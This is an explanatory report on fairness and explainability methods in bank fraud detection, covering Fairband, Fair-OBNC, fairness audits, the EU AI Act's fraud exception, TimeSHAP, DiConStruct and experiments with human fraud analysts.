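Going from 35.2% to 74.2% is a 111% improvement. When Feedzai (2021) announced Fairband that March, its press release first gave a figure of 93%, then "up to 93%, on average", leaving it unclear whether this was a maximum or an average. The company didn't identify the experiment. The number may come from an earlier version of the work, which *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) tested on four datasets.

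The press release reported a smaller fairness gain than the paper did, but it understated the loss in accuracy, which it called a "near-zero sacrifice". FB-auto lost 4.4 points of recall, so a bank would miss 44 more of every 1,000 fraud attempts. In return, it would approve about 411 more honest older applicants a month. Even then, honest applicants in the worse-off age group would be about 1.35 times as likely to be refused as those in the other group. The claim of no extra training cost is better supported, since every search had the same computing budget.

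Fairband is attractive mainly because it works with any kind of model and doesn't require an applicant's group at decision time. But it can only choose from the models it trains, and FairGBM later beat FB-auto on both recall and fairness. Cruz and colleagues also credit CAMELOT for this work.

### Fair-OBNC, step by step

Fairband and FairGBM both trust the fraud labels. Fair-OBNC, the method that the consortium partly funded, is for cases where past discrimination may have made some of them wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues adapted an older technique, Ordering-Based Noise Correction (OBNC), which flips the labels that look most suspicious regardless of group. Their version works like this:

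1. Train a collection of models, called an ensemble, on the data as labelled, leaving out the sensitive attribute.
2. Find the people whose label the ensemble disagrees with. If only one model in ten agrees with a label, its margin is (2 × 1 − 10) / 10 = −0.8.
3. Rank these people, with the strongest disagreement first.
4. Work out how many labels each group would have to change to bring its fraud rate close to the overall rate.
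5. Go down the ranking and flip a label only if this narrows the gap. Stop at a preset limit on flips, or when the remaining disagreements are too weak.

Suppose a group has 1,000 people, 0.5% of whom have a fraud label, while the overall rate is 1%. With a tolerance of 20%, the group's rate has to be between 0.8% and 1.2%. The group has five fraud labels and needs at least eight, so Fair-OBNC changes the three most suspicious "honest" labels to "fraud".

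If the group's rate were 2%, the count would be −8, and the minus sign means the algorithm would change eight labels from fraud to honest. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues explain this correctly in their text, but their printed equation gives +8, which would add fraud labels to a group that already has too many.

Fair-OBNC assumes that a large difference in fraud rates between groups is a labelling error. That makes sense if, for example, investigators used to treat one group more harshly. It makes much less sense if fraudsters actually impersonate older people, because Fair-OBNC would then remove correct fraud labels or add false ones.

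To avoid this difficulty, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues took Variant II of the Bank Account Fraud data and shuffled the age column, so that age was no longer related to fraud. They then flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of labels among applicants aged 50 and over. In some tests they flipped only the honest labels, in some only the fraud labels, and in others both. The experiment's design therefore made any gap between the groups an error.

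The table gives the share of labels that were right after correction, when the researchers had flipped only honest labels. The second column is a calculation from the noise rates:

| Noise in older group | No correction | OBNC | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.975 | 0.752 | 0.979 |
| 10% | about 0.951 | 0.773 | 0.961 |
| 20% | about 0.901 | 0.813 | 0.924 |

Compared with leaving the data uncorrected, Fair-OBNC reduced the number of wrong labels by only about 15% at 5% noise and 23% at 20% noise. Its score at 5% noise was 0.979, far above the 0.752 of the original method, OBNC, but OBNC flipped about 27% of all labels on average and did much worse than no correction.

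It also introduced new errors. At 5% noise, it marked about 20% of the real fraud cases in the older group as honest. It also marked 1.1% of honest younger applicants as fraudsters, although nobody had tampered with that group's labels. Since only about 1% of applicants were fraudulent, the younger group ended up with roughly as many false fraud labels as real ones. These error rates are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings, so careful tuning might lower them.

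The models trained on the corrected data were still fairer. Their demographic parity, measured as the ratio between the groups' flagged shares, was on average 150% higher than without correction, though their TPR was slightly lower. Prevalence sampling, which resamples the data until the groups have equal fraud rates, did almost as well. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe Fair-OBNC's lead at 10% noise as significant, but they ran no significance tests. On this evidence, a bank might as well resample, which is simpler and doesn't change any labels.

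The consortium also helped fund the study that led to Fair-OBNC. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of correcting labels, including OBNC, and found that another, Hybrid Label Noise Correction, gave the best balance of fairness and performance. None of the four authors listed Feedzai as an affiliation.

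### What an audit leaves out

Auditors need to know which group each person belongs to, but banks often lack this information. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) cites privacy concerns and legal limits on collecting it. Some auditors guess ethnicity from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors. Removing the sensitive attribute from a model doesn't solve the problem of bias either. When Kamalaruban and colleagues, some of whom work at the fraud-detection company Featurespace, left gender out of their models, the bias remained, probably because other features were correlated with gender.

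Labels are a harder problem, because a bank finds out whether an applicant was honest only if it opens the account. If it records everyone it refused as a fraudster, the 490 honest older applicants refused in the first section's example count as correctly detected fraud. The measured FPR is then zero in both groups, and the model passes the audit however unfair it is. Leaving refused applicants out of the data gives the same result. This problem is fairly small in the Bank Account Fraud data, because the bank had screened out few people beforehand, mostly on legal grounds. It would be much worse at a bank that had been using a fraud model for years. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of flagged applications and record which turn out to be fraudulent, but the bank would have to pay for the fraud it let through.

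The fairness tree works well for choosing a criterion for account applications, where a flag means a refusal. In card payments, a false alarm blocks an honest purchase, but missed fraud can also hurt the customer, so it isn't obvious whether the model is punitive or assistive. Kamalaruban and colleagues add that a declined payment does more harm when the purchase is for essential goods than when it is for a luxury.

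Even after auditors choose a fairness criterion, they can miss a gap if they only subtract one group's rate from the other's. Kamalaruban and colleagues audited models on two synthetic payment datasets and found no significant difference between men's and women's FPRs until they divided the difference by the larger rate. If a model wrongly flags 0.2% of men's payments and 0.1% of women's, for example, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but the model wrongly flags men's payments twice as often. Feedzai's researchers avoid this problem by using ratios.

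Ratios are limited too, because they don't show why groups differ. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) uses about five million simulated transactions to separate the direct effect of an account's country on the model's decisions from the indirect effect through how the account was used. A bank might defend the indirect effect, because unusual activity is a legitimate warning sign, but the direct effect is harder to justify.

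A neural network's overall flagging rate for one country was 29% higher than the US baseline. This combined a direct effect of +171% with an indirect effect of −141%, which mostly cancelled it out. An ordinary audit would have reported only the 29%. The country labels were invented, so the results don't apply to real countries, and the split depends on the researchers' assumptions about what causes what, but the example is still a good reason to look beyond a single ratio.

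### How the EU AI Act treats fraud detection

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, but these do not oblige banks to check a model for bias if it only detects fraud. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they include judging people's creditworthiness, "except for AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

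This year's amendments to the law mainly changed its timing. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the Annex III requirements, which cover risk management, data governance and human oversight, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, but are otherwise unchanged. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

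The exception doesn't release banks from other laws, and Kamalaruban and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation as one that requires unbiased decisions. The exception also depends on how the bank uses the score. A bank that used a fraud score to help decide how much credit to offer would probably be judging creditworthiness, and the high-risk rules could then apply. This could easily happen with accounts like those in Feedzai's experiments, which came with a credit line.

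## Explaining fraud scores to analysts and testing whether it helps

A fraud analyst has about a minute to deal with each flagged payment. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at a large online retailer. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves payments that score below 500, which are 82.1% of the total, and rejects those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts review the ones in between, where the model is least certain, along with some that the retailer's own rules select.

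The analyst sees the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the history of the card. They then approve the payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. They can't tell from a score of 580 which of these details looked wrong. A post-hoc explanation is meant to identify those details.

### How TimeSHAP divides up a score

Some fraud models are recurrent neural networks, which process a customer's history one event at a time and keep a memory of earlier events. Standard explanation methods consider only the latest event, so they attribute the whole score to it even if the warning sign came days earlier. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) solves this by replacing the values of events anywhere in the history with averages from the training data and measuring how the score changes. CAMELOT, the project behind FairGBM, also funded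 this work.

Suppose a customer makes three payments: a supermarket purchase, a small transfer to a new payee, and a large transfer to the same payee, which the model scores at 0.76. TimeSHAP runs the model on every combination. These scores are invented:

| Payments left on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.08 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.28 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 |
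| All three | 0.76 |

It then shares out the score using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. The method switches the payments on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. Payment 2 adds 0.06 if payment 3 is still off and 0.48 if it is already on. Each happens in half the orders, so payment 2 gets 0.27. Payment 1 lowers the score by 0.04 if payment 3 is already on and otherwise has no effect, so it gets −0.02. Payment 3 gets the remaining 0.49. The three shares add up to 0.74, the difference between the full score and the score with everything off.

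The small transfer looks harmless by itself, but it accounts for over a third of the rise because it makes the large one look much worse.

The same calculation works for features. Switching off the amount, for instance, means replacing it with the average amount in every event. TimeSHAP can also isolate one feature of one event, such as the amount of payment 3.

Each extra event doubles the number of combinations, and the median history in Bento and colleagues' test had about 139 events. They capped the number of combinations at 32,000, which allows an exact answer only for histories of up to about 15 events. TimeSHAP therefore shortens the history first. It splits the history into an older part and a recent part, treats each as one event, and calculates the older part's contribution from four scores. The cut starts just before the latest event and moves back one event at a time. Once the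 older part contributes less than 0.025, TimeSHAP stops and treats that part as a single block. In the example, the first cut puts payments 1 and 2 in the older part, which contributes 0.25. The second cut leaves only payment 1 there, which contributes −0.02, so the search ends.

On 1,000 flagged histories, this had a large effect:

| | Full history | Shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 14 |
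| Share short enough for an exact answer | 10% | 58.3% |
| Variation between repeated runs (standard deviation divided by mean) | 1.71 | 0.98 |

A variation of 0.98 is still high, since it means that an event's contribution varied between runs by about as much as its own size, on average. Shortening can also hide events that affected the score. If one old event raised the score by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, their total would be about zero and TimeSHAP would merge them into the block.

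Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a bank's model for detecting account takeover, where a criminal gets into someone else's account. One customer's history had 286 events and a score of 0.84, but the payment the model was scoring contributed only 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A settings change followed by a login and a payment is a well-known sign of a stolen account, and an analyst who looked only at the current payment could easily have missed the pattern. Across all the flagged histories, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average.

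### How DiConStruct uses concepts

TimeSHAP explains a score through the model's own inputs. The retailer's model had 111 of these, and many inputs to fraud models mean little to an analyst. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, instead use concepts such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history". They train a second model to reproduce the fraud model's score from these concepts:

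1. Experts choose the concepts. For the fraud test, the researchers started with a small sample that people had labelled and used it to label the rest automatically.
2. Experts or an algorithm draw a causal graph, with arrows showing which concepts influence each other and the score.
3. A neural network reads the transaction and estimates each concept's own part, before any influence from the others.
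4. The second model follows the arrows, adding up the influences until it reaches the score. Training adjusts the weights on the arrows so that the concepts match their labels and the final number matches the fraud model's score.
5. To measure how much a concept matters, the second model sets it to "present" or "absent" and recalculates the score.

In the simplest version, the last stage of step 4 is

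log-odds of the score = *b* + the sum of (weight × log-odds of the concept).

Suppose *b* = −1, a suspicious device has a likelihood of 90% and a weight of 0.8, and a good history has a likelihood of 20% and a weight of −0.5. The sum is −1 + 1.76 + 0.69 = 1.45, which gives a score of 81%. If the likelihood of a suspicious device were 10%, the score would fall to 11%. An analyst would see that the device was the main reason for the flag.

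The test used an online retailer's payments, limited to the uncertain ones that people would most likely review. The match in the table is 100% minus the average error, so 96.6% means the copied score was off by 3.4 points on average.

| Method | Match with the fraud model's score | Concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, same weights for every payment | 96.6% | 82.6% |
| DiConStruct, weights that vary by payment | 99.3% | 82.5% |
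| Concept bottleneck (an earlier concept method), trained to copy the score | 96.2% | 82.6% |
| Neural network that only copies the score | 97.9% | – |

The version that scored 99.3% receives the fraud model's score as an input, which makes the result less impressive. Without that input, DiConStruct does hardly better than the concept bottleneck. Its clearer advantage is that it leaves the fraud model unchanged. A concept bottleneck that made the fraud decisions itself caught 47.5% of fraud at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 63.4% for the original model.

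"Causal" here refers to what influences the model's score, not to what causes fraud. If the fraud model wrongly treats a certain type of phone as a sign of fraud, a good explanation should reflect that mistake. The fraud model uses the raw inputs, not the concepts, so the arrows don't describe its inner workings.

The causal reading also depends on having the right graph and a complete set of concepts, which Moreira and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. The results can't confirm the graph, because the match was still 96.4%, almost the same as with the best graph, when the researchers removed all the arrows between concepts and kept only those leading to the score. In step 5, the researchers call the result a concept's total effect, but they describe holding the other concepts fixed, which would leave out any influence that passes through them.

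### The first test on analysts

Moreira and colleagues measured how well DiConStruct copied the score, and Bento and colleagues had experts confirm that TimeSHAP's explanations made sense. Neither group tested whether analysts made better decisions. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?*, using three older explanation methods at the online retailer. That study also had CAMELOT funding.

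- LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a payment and fits a simple formula to their scores.
- SHAP (in a version for tree models) calculates Shapley values for the features of a single payment.
- TreeInterpreter follows the payment down each decision tree and adds up how much each split changed the score.

Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 payments from the uncertain range. They first saw only the payment data, then the score as well, and finally also the six features that mattered most according to one of the methods. Jesus and colleagues chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, so guessing would be right about half the time.

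| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

In his 2025 slides, Bizarro says analysts were faster but less accurate with explanations than with data alone. The paper supports the claim about speed, since all three explanation methods led to significantly faster decisions. The claim about accuracy is much weaker, because the drops of 2.3 to 5.5 points with explanations were not statistically significant. The only drop reported as significant came from showing the score without an explanation, and its p-value of 0.08 would fail the usual 0.05 threshold.

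The test was also too small to be conclusive. Jesus and colleagues chose the number of payments to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real loss of 5 points. Because the analysts always started with data alone, some of the gain in speed may have come from practice.

### The follow-up with Carnegie Mellon

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Feedzai, including Jesus and Bizarro, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2024. Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first design was too far from the analysts' real work and made several changes:

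| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Choices | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Money lost through mistakes |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Fake explanations for comparison | None | Random features, and irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase |

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some cost a retailer more than others. The researchers estimated that missing a fraud costs three times the payment's value and that blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times its value. The second figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. They divided the total cost of the mistakes by what the retailer would earn from all the honest customers, now and later, if analysts made no mistakes.

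| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time | Passed to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
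| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The first study's main finding about accuracy did not hold. Showing the score now made analysts significantly more accurate, and accuracy with explanations was 4 to 7 points higher than with data alone. The artificial fraud rate may be part of the reason, because analysts who expected fraud to be fairly rare would have approved too many payments when half were fraudulent. But the researchers changed several things at once, so no one can tell which mattered most. Bizarro's slides, from a year after the AAAI conference, still give only the 2021 result.

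Even the improved accuracy doesn't mean much, because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any of the seven conditions, but would lose the retailer about 13% of its revenue if all payments had the same value. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the score alone.

Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, though still faster than with data alone. The researchers' method implies that the times in the table include ten minutes added for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. If so, the analysts' own work took about 44 seconds with data alone, 38 with the score and 42 to 49 with an explanation. Explanations would then have saved senior analysts' time, but little or none of the first analyst's.

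The fake explanations led to much the same decisions as the real ones, even though analysts rated the information as much worse when the features were random or irrelevant. Asking analysts whether they liked the explanations would therefore have been a misleading way to judge whether they worked. Real explanations also made analysts feel more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which also had the highest losses.

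The study had only three analysts, so it can't show whether beginners would benefit more. The analysts also had little time to get used to each method and no feedback on their mistakes, which they would normally get at work. In interviews afterwards, they asked to see how often past explanations had been right and to have the important details together on one screen. TimeSHAP and DiConStruct might do better than the methods tested, since TimeSHAP can point to an earlier event and DiConStruct uses more familiar terms, but neither study included them.

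### Other uses for explanations

An explanation that doesn't help an analyst review a single payment could still help the people who build or check the model. They have more than a minute, and they can average over thousands of explanations, which should reduce the variation between runs.

Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP and found that the customer's age was one of the features that raised scores most, which gave them a reason to look for bias. A later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often. But the audit would have found this without TimeSHAP, and an explanation can't replace an audit. For example, Kamalaruban and colleagues trained models without gender and the bias remained, but an explanation of those models would show no contribution from gender.

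The argument for using explanations to debug models is stronger. Bizarro's slides include an image model that recognised horses correctly, but only by detecting a photographer's copyright notice. Measuring accuracy on similar photographs wouldn't reveal this. In TimeSHAP's more modest example, two features never contributed to any score, and the researchers found that each had the same value in every history. A simple check of the data would also have caught this.

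The main regulatory argument for explanations is that they could allow banks to use better models. Bento and colleagues write that banks and regulators avoid recurrent networks because they can't see how the networks work. A bank may also want to tell a customer why it refused a payment, but the reason it gives depends on the explanation method. When Jesus and colleagues compared the six features each method picked for the same payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed on 53% of them, and LIME and TreeInterpreter on only 23.5%. A bank could therefore give two quite different reasons for the same refusal, so it would need evidence that its chosen method reflects what the model did.

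### Which cases to send to a person

The retailer sent its analysts the payments that the model was unsure about. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes learning to defer, which also estimates how likely each person is to be right and gives the case to the person or model with the best chance. Training such a system takes decisions from many analysts, which are hard to collect, so Feedzai (2025) released OpenL2D, a program that simulates analysts' decisions, and FiFAR, a dataset with decisions by 50 simulated analysts on 30,000 cases. The applicants in these cases are not real either, because Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2023) built FiFAR from the synthetic Bank Account Fraud data, although Feedzai's announcement, as carried by FF News, calls the cases "real-world". In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, Feedzai's cost-sensitive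 method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. Learning to defer works less well when fraud changes, because the estimates of who is likely to be right become unreliable. To address this, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how uncertain the system is and switch to a different way of assigning cases when necessary. They report better results than existing methods in fraud detection. A bank's gain from the cost-sensitive method would depend on how closely the simulated analysts resemble real ones, and the accuracy of the retailer's analysts changed considerably from one experiment to the next.
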